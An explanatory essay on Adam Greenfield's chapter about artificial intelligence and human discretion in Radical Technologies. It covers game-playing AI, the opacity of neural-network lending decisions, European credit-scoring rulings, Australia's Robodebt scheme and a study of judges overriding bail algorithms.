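# Adam Greenfield on artificial intelligence and human discretion in Radical Technologies

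## The book and its chapter on artificial intelligence

*Radical Technologies: The Design of Everyday Life* is a critical guide to digital technologies by the American writer and urbanist Adam Greenfield. Verso, a left-wing publisher, published it in June 2017. The ninth chapter, "Artificial intelligence: The eclipse of human discretion", is about machines that make judgments people used to make. Greenfield argues that as machines take over these judgments, people lose the power to decide, and with it the power to hold anyone responsible for decisions.

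Little of the chapter is free to read. The magazine Purple reprinted its opening in the spring/summer 2022 issue as Greenfield's *artificial intelligence the eclipse of human discretion* (2022), but only two full sentences and most of a third are available on the magazine's website without a subscription. The Internet Archive holds a scan of the whole book, Greenfield's *Radical technologies* (2017), but restricts access to everything except the catalogue record and contents list. Reviewers quote a few more lines. The opening is relevant to the first half of the thesis, which is about deciding. Greenfield was most explicit about responsibility in Lawrence's *Emerging Technology*, a 2017 interview with Mathew Lawrence of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank.

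### From enthusiast to critic

Greenfield spent more than a decade building the kind of technology he now criticizes. After a degree in cultural studies and five years in the US Army, he became an information architect, planning the structure and navigation of large websites. He rose to head of information architecture at the Tokyo office of Razorfish, a web consultancy. From 2008 to 2010 he was head of design direction for user interface and services at Nokia, the Finnish phone maker. He then founded a New York design practice for cities, and in 2013 moved to London as the first Senior Urban Fellow at LSE Cities, an urban research centre at the London School of Economics.

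Greenfield described his change of mind at a London event on 27 July 2017, transcribed in Virtual Futures' *Radical Technologies* (2017). By 2002 he had worked on about fifty corporate websites and hated the work. Razorfish's slogan in those days was that everything that can become digital will. He asked people what would come after the web, and nearly all held up their phones, which then had small green screens with four or five lines of text. Anne Galloway instead told him about ubiquitous computing, the plan to put sensors, processors and displays into buildings, vehicles and clothing, on the assumption that chips would soon be so cheap that nobody would mind if some failed. This struck him as the future, and he wrote his first book, *Everyware* (2006), about it.

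Greenfield's hopes were highest when Apple launched the iPhone in June 2007. He went to Nokia to help make a competitor for the people Apple was not reaching. By his figures, Nokia then had 70% of the Chinese market for mobile devices and 80% of the Indian one. He expected that fishermen in East Africa would use these devices to check the price of fish before landing their catch, and that women would use them to learn about family planning. He told the audience that some of this may have happened on a small scale, but that the large-scale result was "the capture of all of these technologies and all these ambitions by capital". He said he did not see until 2008 or even 2010 that the users had become the product.

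He described a second, narrower reversal to Lawrence. For years he had campaigned for cities to open their data to everyone, so that residents could use what officials and a few favoured companies kept to themselves. He reconsidered after seeing Gamergate, the online harassment campaign that began in 2014, and realising how easily people could use a public database of municipal workers' salaries and home addresses against them. He offered a "mea culpa" for his open-data advocacy, and another for the techno-libertarian optimism he had shared in the 1990s. In both cases he had judged a technology by what its designers meant it to do.

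### Judging a technology by its use

The book's method follows from those mistakes. Greenfield told the Virtual Futures audience to take nothing on faith from promoters, vendors or anyone with a financial stake in a technology, and to be equally wary of forecasts from "the doomy end of the spectrum". He advised them to look instead at what happens when actual communities use the technology. Fox (2017), in a review also titled *Radical Technologies*, connects this rule with the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does.

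A cheap webcam shows how the rule works. Its maker promises that parents can watch over a sleeping baby. But as Greenfield explained in the same talk, a camera that sells for ten pounds leaves no margin for security, so strangers with the right search engine can find the feeds of cameras whose owners never set a password. By Greenfield's rule, the exposed feed is as much a fact about the product as the maker's promise. It is also a fact about the business model, since a secure camera is possible but earns less. The rule therefore tests a machine together with the people who sell and run it, and a bad result does not show that the machine would do the same harm under other owners. Greenfield would not dispute this, since he blames capitalism far more often than engineering. He uses "radical" in his title in its old sense of going to the root, because these technologies fundamentally change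 people's relations with their surroundings, whether or not they liberate anyone.

This method leads him to the book's general claim that information processing is colonizing everyday life. People now use a device for activities they used to manage among themselves, such as finding a restaurant or getting across town. The device turns the activity into data, a company's software selects the options shown on the screen, and the user picks from those. Fox gives the example of Google's home assistant, which by default booked tables through OpenTable, a reservation service that takes a cut from the restaurant. The diner notices only that booking has become easy. Two people standing on the same corner may see different maps, prices and headlines without knowing whose reasons produced the difference.

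Greenfield himself gave Lawrence a smaller and perhaps better example. Friends in a pub used to take turns buying rounds. With Venmo, an American payment app, they settle up on the spot, and after a while nobody remembers the custom or the small mutual debts that went with it. No one set out to abolish the habit. An app may not deserve so much of the blame for weaker friendships, and a newspaper article about Venmo is weak evidence that it does. Still, the example shows how he thinks of discretion in the AI chapter, as something people did for each other without thinking it important, which disappears because a convenient system has no place for it.

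The rule is hard to apply to technologies this new, and Greenfield admitted at Virtual Futures that "we don't have a lot of that to go on". The shortage affects some parts of a chapter on artificial intelligence more than others. By 2017 lenders were already leaving decisions to software, so he could examine actual practice. No machine had the full range of human abilities, so he could only make forecasts about one, like the promoters and doomsayers he distrusts.

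### What discretion is

Discretion is the freedom of a person who decides a case to weigh its circumstances and depart from the usual rule. Suppose a city adds a late fee to any parking fine that goes unpaid for thirty days. On day forty, a man explains to a clerk that he has spent the month in hospital. She believes him and waives the fee. Whoever wrote the rule had not thought of hospital stays, but she decided that his mattered and signed the waiver. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a decision and can face sanctions for it. If the man turns out to be the clerk's cousin, her supervisor can demand an explanation and discipline her. Contestability is the power of the person affected to challenge a decision and change it. If the clerk had refused, the man could have appealed to her supervisor and perhaps got the fee back.

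The classic study of such decisions is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. Lipsky looked at teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with people face to face, and argued that their choices and routines together amount to the policy that citizens actually get. These workers have too many cases and too little time, and no rulebook covers every situation, so they need discretion. They also use it to ration help and to favour the people they find deserving. A clerk who waives the fee for a polite man in a good coat may refuse a ruder man with the same hospital letter. Any account of what is lost when machines decide has to subtract these uses of discretion.

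The city could replace its clerk with software whose rules programmers write by hand, in which case the hospital patient pays unless somebody foresaw a case like his. Or it could use machine learning, which means building software by fitting it to data. Programmers would feed in thousands of old cases along with the clerks' decisions, and the software would learn which features of a case tended to go with a waiver. It could then make exceptions that no programmer wrote down. Much software of this kind is a neural network, a machine-learning model whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights set during training, which makes the reasons for its decisions hard to work out. It might waive the fee exactly as often as the clerk did, yet nobody could tell one man why he had to pay and his neighbour did not.

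Greenfield calls the judgment that machines exercise "synthetic discretion". This is a better phrase than "automated rules" because, in using it, he concedes that the machine does more than apply a rule. His complaint must therefore be about who holds the discretion and whether anyone can question them, not about software being rigid.

### How chapters seven to nine build on one another

The chapter on artificial intelligence in Radical Technologies is the last of three consecutive chapters, which deal in turn with work, knowledge and judgment. They are titled "Automation: The annihilation of work", "Machine learning: The algorithmic production of knowledge" and "Artificial intelligence: The eclipse of human discretion".

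The automation chapter is about tasks and the people who earn a living from them. Truck driving was the most common job in 29 of the 50 American states, and Greenfield expected it to be among the first jobs automated. In *radical technologies*, a review for the Australian magazine The Monthly, Ludlam writes that Greenfield takes a position between those who trust technology to create more jobs than it destroys and those who think the collapse of work is certain and close. Greenfield borrows a blogger's word, "the Unnecessariat", for people who are no longer useful to the economy. A driver who loses a job to automation loses an income and whatever say the job gave over how the work was done. Greenfield made the point about losing a say to Lawrence, using the example of a café cashier who had a new camera mounted on her till. She did not know what it was for and had no power to refuse it.

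In the machine-learning chapter, the machine produces a finding about the world, often about a person, such as that this applicant will probably repay or that a burglary will probably happen on this street. *We Can Remember It for You Wholesale* (2017), Public Seminar's review of the book, summarizes Greenfield's objections: the algorithms cannot make allowance for someone's class, race or circumstances as a considerate person would, and they can absorb the bias of the institutions whose records they learn from. Lipsky's clerks had biases too, but a prejudiced clerk affects only one counter, while a model affects every counter where an institution installs it.

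A bank may show a loan officer the software's prediction and leave the choice to the officer, or it may let the prediction decide. The ninth chapter begins with the second arrangement, in which judgment has moved to the machine. Greenfield opens by bringing together the efforts described in the rest of the book: collecting data, building ever more detailed models of the world, and developing synthetic discretion. Taken together, he writes, these efforts have "a distinct directionality to them". The people who combine them are "each acting for their own reasons", and they all arrive at "the edge of the human".

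The phrase about separate reasons is easy to overlook, but it matters. If nobody planned the result, nobody is obviously answerable for it, and the accountability problem starts well before a machine rejects a loan application.

In the next sentence, though, Greenfield is already "at the shores of a general artificial intelligence". General AI is a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. (Superintelligence, a term from the wider debate about AI risk, is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.) The step to general AI is a long one. Software that scores loan applications takes discretion away from loan officers but can do nothing else, and a reader can accept everything Greenfield says about such software while doubting that it leads to general AI. His worry about responsibility applies to any machine that institutions trust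 enough to let it decide, whether or not general AI is ever built.

### Reception

Reviewers mostly admired the book. The Guardian made it book of the day, and its critic Steven Poole called it "a landmark primer and spur to more informed and effective opposition", in passages that appear in Boing Boing's *An important, lyrical, critical book about the future of "Smart Cities"* (2017). Armando Fox, a computer scientist who had invited Greenfield to speak at a conference in 2009, thought it should be required reading for people who work on new technology, but found it "overtly polemical" in places.

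The complaints bear more directly on chapter nine. Ludlam urged his friends to read the book. His one criticism was that Greenfield goes only to the edge of fully realized AI, and he asked for a separate book on the subject. The reviewer in Public Seminar objected to the humanism, arguing that Greenfield shows that machines work differently from people but not why the difference should alarm anyone, because he never says what "the human" is or what makes it valuable. Greenfield had heard this from others too. He told Lawrence, "That's a fair critique," and said he hoped to address it in his next book.

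## From game-playing programs to general AI

Greenfield argues that technology is bringing people to "the edge of the human", citing machines that can do what only people could do before. An encyclopedia's summary of the chapter mentions a program that wins at the board game Go and a computer-made painting in the style of Rembrandt. The reviewer in Public Seminar adds the earlier chess computer Deep Blue.

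### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It searched a branching tree of possible games from the current position, trying its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies, then its answers to those replies, and so on. No computer can follow that tree to the end. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that a chess game lasts about 80 moves with about 35 choices at each, which gives a 124-digit number of possible games. Deep Blue therefore stopped partway and scored each position it had reached. Its engineers had written the scoring formula by hand, with credit for such things as extra pieces and a safe king.

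The program then worked backwards. Suppose one move allows two replies, which lead to scores of +1 and 0. A sensible opponent will choose the second, so the move is worth 0. If another move allows even one reply that leads to −1, the program can drop it without looking at the remaining replies, because the first move is better. Shortcuts like this save a great deal of work. Deep Blue could also examine 200 million positions a second, compared with Kasparov's two, according to Schaeffer (2001) in *A Gamut of Games*.

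Greenfield was unimpressed. In a passage from the chapter that Public Seminar quotes, he says that "there's something mechanical about this" and that it does not feel like intelligence because it "isn't anything like intelligence". He is judging the machine by its method. Kasparov found good moves after considering a handful of positions, while Deep Blue had to search millions. Its chess knowledge was in the formula, and its engineers had decided in advance what makes a position good, so much of the judgment in its play was theirs.

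Deep Blue beat Kasparov, even though it arguably did not think. A bank likewise does not need a machine that thinks as its loan officers do, or thinks at all, to replace them.

### AlphaGo

Go has about 250 choices per move and games of about 150 moves, and nobody had written a good formula for scoring its positions. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, replaced the formula with neural networks. One of them, the policy network, proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training adjusted its weights to make moves that led to wins more likely. The copy eventually beat the original in more than 80% of games.

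A second network, the value network, estimates who is winning. When Silver and colleagues trained it on human games, it memorized the results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same outcome. They solved this by training it on 30 million new positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself.

A tree search combines the two networks. In each simulated line of play, AlphaGo favors moves that have scored well so far, and adds a bonus for moves that the policy network gives a high probability but the search has seldom tried. At the end of the line, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick play-out to the end of the game, and uses this average to update the score of every move in the line. After many simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

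In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. A stronger version played Lee Sedol in Seoul the following March. Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’*, calls Lee the world's best player and reports that AlphaGo won 4–1 while tens of millions watched online. Lee won his one game with an inspired move that fans named the Touch of God. AlphaGo's moves made the stronger impression on Greenfield. When Lawrence mentioned one unlike any the champion had ever seen, and called it the eclipse of human imagination, Greenfield answered, "That ought to scare us half to death."

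He also told Lawrence that AlphaGo and its successors "are designing their own core logics", which goes too far. DeepMind's engineers wrote the search procedure, laid out the networks and made winning the goal. The programs learned through training what a good position looks like, which is a large part of the design and makes their reasons hard to understand.

AlphaGo differs from Deep Blue in degree, since it searches too. Without search, its networks played about as well as the best earlier Go programs, which had reached strong amateur level. It needed search to reach professional strength. Against Fan Hui it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because it chose them better. Silver and colleagues thought this was "perhaps closer to how humans play". They also found that the network trained on human moves worked better inside the search than a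 stronger copy trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. If mechanical search rules out intelligence, it counts against AlphaGo as well, and the part of AlphaGo that looks least mechanical learned from people.

### The Next Rembrandt

A game-playing program can judge its play by whether it wins, but a portrait has no such score. The Next Rembrandt, a 2016 project for the Dutch bank ING, worked around this by measuring existing paintings. Greenfield described the process in an undated interview, *The Technosceptic*. The team digitized all the verified Rembrandts and measured features such as the distance between the eyes. The typical subject was a lone white man in his early thirties looking over his right shoulder. The team's algorithms then used this analysis to generate a new portrait. Greenfield called the project "fatuous", but admitted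 that he could not have picked the result out from among real Rembrandts.

On this account, people made most of the interesting choices. They chose Rembrandt and what to measure, and they decided that a new Rembrandt should look like the average of the old ones. The last choice is odd, because Rembrandt did not base his paintings of biblical scenes, his wife and his own ageing face on an average. Greenfield's inability to spot the fake does not prove much either, because, as he says, he is not an art historian.

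His worry still holds despite these objections, because it was about what happens to artists. If software can turn out endless Rembrandts without Rembrandt's consent, it can do the same to anyone who leaves a body of work behind. At Virtual Futures he recalled advertising people who agreed that machines could replace car workers and nurses but not creative directors. He told them that a Markov chain, a simple statistical model that picks each item based on what usually followed the previous one, could produce new campaigns out of a century of old ones. A client who likes such a campaign will not ask whether the software was creative.

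### Combining the pieces

The chapter opens with a forecast based on cases like these. Once separate groups "fuse" data collection, modelling and synthetic discretion "in instrumental ensembles", Greenfield writes, the result is a general AI that can "take up the world as it is", find meaning in events and intervene in them. According to the encyclopedia's summary, the chapter adds that machines will soon have "an effectively human level of cognitive ability", and that it is hard to see how anyone could prevent this. The difficulty of prevention follows from the opening passage, since stopping one group changes little if many groups each have a good reason to add a piece.

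However, a machine can have all three abilities and still be narrow. A driverless van collects data through its cameras, keeps a model of the street and decides when to brake, but it cannot assess a loan. The three abilities are enough for one job, while general AI has to cover all jobs. Deep Blue could not play Go, AlphaGo could not play chess, and combining them would produce a machine for two games. Success at a hard task also does not show that a program's method would work elsewhere, just as a pupil who memorizes the answers can get the same mark as one who understands the subject.

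Greenfield could have made a stronger argument from the methods behind the machines than from the machines themselves. DeepMind had earlier built a program that learned to play old Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, without being told what objects such as aliens were. Taylor reports that almost the same algorithm later controlled the cooling at a Google data centre, where it cut the electricity bill by up to 40%. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned games from their rules alone. The London Review of Books reported that after four hours of learning chess it could beat Stockfish, the best rival program. The same general method worked in several fields, though engineers had to train it afresh for each. In August 2016 Taylor thought it too early to say whether larger networks would progress from recognizing a cat's face to grasping the general concept of a cat, let alone "authenticity".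 Greenfield had little more evidence than this when he wrote the chapter.

Taylor also mentions that Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, has said that his plan was to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". So the company behind one of Greenfield's main examples was aiming at general AI from the start, which counts against the idea that nobody planned the result. Other people's separate reasons still matter, because someone has to supply the data and buy the products. But if a few companies build general AI on purpose, using computing power that hardly anyone else can afford, it will be fairly clear who should be held responsible.

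### Creative and sentient machines

Ludlam attributed the book's caution about fully realized AI to Greenfield's preference for analysing the present over writing science fiction. Greenfield was less cautious in front of an audience at Virtual Futures, where a man asked him whether robots could be creative and, if so, whether that would mean "a kind of singularity". The Singularity is a supposed point at which self-improving machines change the world faster than people can follow. Greenfield said he did not believe in it and called it "a human ideology" that does not match the nature of nonhuman intelligence. But he did expect creative machines, and said that "relatively soon" algorithmic systems would produce expressive structures for their own pleasure, or for something indistinguishable from pleasure. He said they would be sentient, and asked what rights the law would give them and what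 place people would make for them other than slavery.

These answers are compatible, since a machine could have feelings without setting off runaway self-improvement. But the prediction of sentience has little support. Greenfield argued from animals, saying that birdsong and whalesong do more than convey information and that the animals take pleasure in them. He had once tried to find something that only humans do and found almost nothing. This removes one reason to think that machines can never be creative, but it gives no reason to expect that they soon will be. Birds and whales, unlike software, have nervous systems and share a long evolutionary history with people.

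Greenfield argued from creativity to sentience by treating something indistinguishable from pleasure as pleasure. He had taken the opposite approach with Deep Blue, denying it intelligence because of how it found its moves, even though they were good enough to beat a champion.

Greenfield set a stricter test in an interview about art with Matt DM, the founder of Asia Art Tours. He said the real achievement for a machine would be to invent a game as captivating as chess or Go. He would call a machine creative only if its works expressed its own experience of the world. The Next Rembrandt fails by that standard. He did not think machines were there yet, and they "may indeed never quite get there at all", which is hard to reconcile with "relatively soon". In both conversations he added that machines might make art, or might already be making it, on a scale that people cannot perceive. That is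 a strange claim from a writer who wants technologies judged by what happens when people use them, because no observation could count against it.

### Why the difference should matter

Greenfield's remarks about animals make the objection in Public Seminar harder to answer. The reviewer cited the Deep Blue passage alongside another in which Greenfield says that ageing people struggle to absorb new information, while an algorithm that can learn at all can keep learning indefinitely. The reviewer found the reasoning circular because machines seem to trouble Greenfield simply for being inhuman. The reviewer also faulted him for ignoring Donna Haraway and Rosi Braidotti, theorists who question narrow definitions of the human. Greenfield himself told the Virtual Futures audience that he could not draw a firm line around the human, so he cannot base his alarm on human uniqueness.

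In a discussion with Lawrence about a world without work, Greenfield conceded that unnamed readers with a similar complaint had made "a fair critique." He partly answered it by saying "I need a project" and explaining that he does not feel good about himself unless he is producing something useful for other people. That is a reason to mind losing work to a machine, and it would be just as good a reason if the machine thought exactly as a person does.

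A second answer comes up in the interview with Matt DM, who asked about the Bushido Project, in which engineers programmed a robot arm to copy a master swordsman. Greenfield guessed that masters who think of their practice as an art might not mind if machines carried on their methods, but that those who think of it as a spiritual way would resist. For the second group, it matters that a person practises, even if a machine can copy the sword stroke perfectly. Something similar may be true of discretion. A man who explains to a clerk why he paid late wants his money back, but he may also want somebody to listen. Greenfield therefore has a reason to care who decides, even where a machine decides just as well.

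### The forecast in 2026

Some of Greenfield's predictions about work can now be measured. In *Adam Greenfield on Radical Technologies* (2017), a set of videos for his publisher, he warned that AI "will not be limited to automating away physical labour". The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects in which evaluators find its work at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

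In thirteen months the best result rose from one project in forty to about two in five. Greenfield was right that desk work was not safe. More than half of the projects still fell short of a professional's standard, so the best system cannot yet do the full range of intellectual tasks, but it is far closer to doing so than anything he could examine in 2017. In his opening passage he imagined separate capabilities coming together, but companies instead trained single large models on material from every subject and then gave them tools. A freelance client can still reject the work, so a high score does not mean that anyone has handed over the decision.

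In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond recombining old work. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This is not quite the invented game that Greenfield asked for, because people had posed the question, but nobody could have found the answer by averaging existing proofs. Lean can also confirm the proof without anyone knowing how the model came up with it, whereas no such check exists for a decision about whether a month in hospital excuses a late payment.

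## Why delegated decisions are hard to explain or appeal

Someone who thinks a bank was wrong to refuse them a loan has to ask for reasons or appeal. Greenfield argues that neural networks eliminate both options. He made this argument in his interview with Lawrence by comparing a bank that employs a loan officer with one that relies on a network.

### The loan officer and the network

A loan officer can give reasons for a decision. Greenfield imagined one who approves an applicant for his credit history and references, and another who turns him down because "he looked shifty" and his paperwork did not check out. The officer was accountable for the decision, and the bank had procedures for reversing bad ones. Greenfield told Lawrence that this arrangement held "not particularly often at all, but at least in principle".

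A network's decisions are based on correlations. In Greenfield's example, people who fill in a loan application in block capitals repay at a different rate from everyone else, and training captures this correlation. If an applicant who wrote in capitals is refused, the bank cannot tell him why, because it does not know whether his handwriting or something else led to the refusal. Greenfield concludes that the decision "won't be subject to review or appeal". He thinks the call for algorithmic accountability is well-meaning but "misguided", because people are asking for reasons that nobody can supply. He expected the problem to get worse as programs like AlphaGo developed more of their own methods.

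The bank can inspect everything inside its network, including every weight, without finding a reason such as "his paperwork didn't check out". The network turns the application form into a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes the totals through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It repeats this process with the results, layer after layer, until it produces a single score. By then it has combined every item on the form with the others, so a missed payment may greatly lower one applicant's score and have no effect on another's, depending on their incomes, ages and perhaps handwriting.

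Loan officers' real reasons can be hidden too. An officer who blames the paperwork may have disliked the applicant's accent, and nobody can examine the officer's brain to find out. But other people can dispute a stated reason. If an officer refuses a loan because the applicant "looked shifty", a supervisor who hears that can recognize it as a bad reason and overrule the officer.

Greenfield is right that a missing reason matters, but he concludes too quickly that it ends appeal and accountability. A bank can reopen a case and have an employee decide it afresh from payslips and bank statements, without finding out why the network rejected the application. A regulator can fine a bank for refusing too many creditworthy people from one neighbourhood, however the software reached its decisions. A bank can also explain a refusal perfectly and still decline to change it. Opacity removes the explanation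 and makes a refusal harder to contest, because the applicant has to guess which facts to dispute. It need not affect accountability, since the bank chose the network and can answer for what it does.

### What would have changed the result

Suppose a lender gives 2 points for every £1,000 of income, deducts 10 for each missed payment and approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has missed one payment scores 60 minus 10, or 50, so the lender turns her down. She would have been approved if she had not missed the payment, or if she had earned £35,000.

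This is a useful answer. If the missed payment is a clerical error, she can prove it and get the loan. If she did miss the payment, she knows how much more she would have to earn. She can also object to the rule itself, under which one missed payment cancels out £5,000 of income, and she can see that it applies to everyone.

A lender that uses a neural network can still partly explain a refusal to an applicant. It can delete a missed payment from her application, run the network again and see whether the refusal turns into an approval. It could test Greenfield's example of an application written in block capitals the same way, by entering an identical one in lower case. So he was wrong to suggest that the bank could never find out whether the handwriting mattered.

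However, the test covers only her case. The network might approve her without the missed payment and refuse a neighbour who has a higher income and has never missed one. Several changes might each have got her the loan, and the lender can choose which to mention, perhaps the missed payment rather than her postcode. Testing one item can also mislead, because the network may have learned the same thing from other items that are correlated with it. Even a correct answer does not justify the decision. If she learns that writing in lower-case letters would have got her the loan, she knows what to do next time but not why handwriting should count.

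### Two European rulings

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect people. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted it in two cases about credit scores, both relevant to Greenfield's claim that appeal disappears.

The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to delete the errors. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its methods, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions, but those customers generally did not have the details either. Greenfield's opening passage fits this arrangement well,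 since separate parties acted for their own reasons and nobody was obviously answerable for the result.

The CJEU (2023) closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. Such scoring is therefore illegal unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

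The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that cost €10 a month. The credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had judged her a bad risk. It explained that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in terms she could understand. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step is enough, and a company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

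The court also said it could be a sufficient explanation to tell someone how much the result would have changed with different data. A lender that uses a neural network can often do that, though the explanation has the gaps described above.

In both cases the companies had the information and withheld it, so neither ruling shows that anyone can fully explain a neural network. But the second ruling does make the company responsible when its network can't be explained. A lender that cannot give an adequate explanation may have to switch to simpler software, such as a points system. Greenfield treated opacity as a fact that people who demand accountability have to accept. Banks choose their software, though, and a law can discourage them from choosing opaque systems.

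Greenfield's qualifier "in principle" applies to these rights too. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the rules on access, but more than five years later CK was still in court trying to get her explanation. Most people would have bought a different phone contract rather than pursue the case for that long.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that accountability can fail badly even when a system doesn't use a neural network. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used software to look for welfare overpayments. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the average with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference, and anyone who could not do so received a bill.

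Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The software averages his earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and records that amount as undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights he was out of work. He now owes money unless he can find his old payslips.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

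The Robodebt software had no discretion, synthetic or otherwise. The official inquiry called it "a system of business rules" and "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It replaced compliance officers who had some discretion and who talked to recipients, read their files and asked employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes for income they had earned five years earlier. A whistleblower complained that staff could not check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied, according to extracts from the inquiry's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. A pilot had suggested that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong.

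Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law, so officials did not need to inspect the software to see the problem. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said that the way of assessing income would not change. Recipients could win their own appeals, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, but these rulings did not change the rule. The inquiry found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports. The government could have made the cases public by taking them to the tribunal's second tier, but it did not, and the rulings stayed out of public view while the software sent out more bills.

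The inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that officials had deceived the ombudsman, who investigated in 2017 and let the scheme continue. Its recommendations included a clear route to review, plain explanations of automated decisions, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. These measures are roughly the algorithmic accountability that Greenfield called misguided. The averaging rule was so simple that an outside expert would have found its flaw quickly.

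The sanctions came late and were paid mostly with public money. The commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department in 2015, and the other had misled the ombudsman. The investigators referred neither for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the other evidence was too weak.

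In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement with A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million from an earlier settlement. People who had paid the government money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, lists October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed ones, so someone who got a false bill in 2016 may wait twelve years for full compensation.

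Robodebt fits Greenfield's diagnosis poorly because opacity in his sense played no part in it, but it supports his broader worry much better. An officer allowed to make phone calls could have caught many of these errors, and the government designed the scheme to avoid paying for one. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan 2025) argues that the harms of automated decisions depend on the organizations and politics around them. Robodebt is an example, since its arithmetic did no harm until a department acted on it.

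### Judges who override the algorithm

The officer with the telephone may also be wrong, and the best evidence on this point goes against Greenfield. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm gives each defendant a risk score and recommends release or detention, but the judge can override it. By law the judge may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

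A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm releases the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

That leaves a gap in the data, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges' records therefore give some idea of how defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers extended this pattern across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below a given risk score had gone free.

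The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They were no more experienced than the others, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey they said they gave weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, which the algorithm had no data on. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

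This is hard evidence for the suspicion Lipsky's work raises about discretion in general. A defendant who is assigned one of the weaker judges would probably be better off if nobody could override the software. The evidence also complicates the European remedy, since a right to human intervention may give an applicant a reviewer who makes worse decisions than the machine.

The study does not cover every kind of discretion. Bail judges have a single legal goal, which makes it possible to count their mistakes. A clerk who waives a late fee for a man who was in hospital is deciding what the city ought to forgive, rather than making a prediction, so no later event will prove her right or wrong. The best judges' results also suggest that human review is likely to help when the reviewer learns something relevant that the software lacked, such as proof that an applicant's missed payment was a clerical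 error.

Even when the algorithm is more accurate, that does not settle who must answer for its errors. It will still recommend detention for some people who would have come to court and committed no crime. If one of them loses his job because he spent three weeks in jail, telling him that the error rate has fallen does not answer his grievance.

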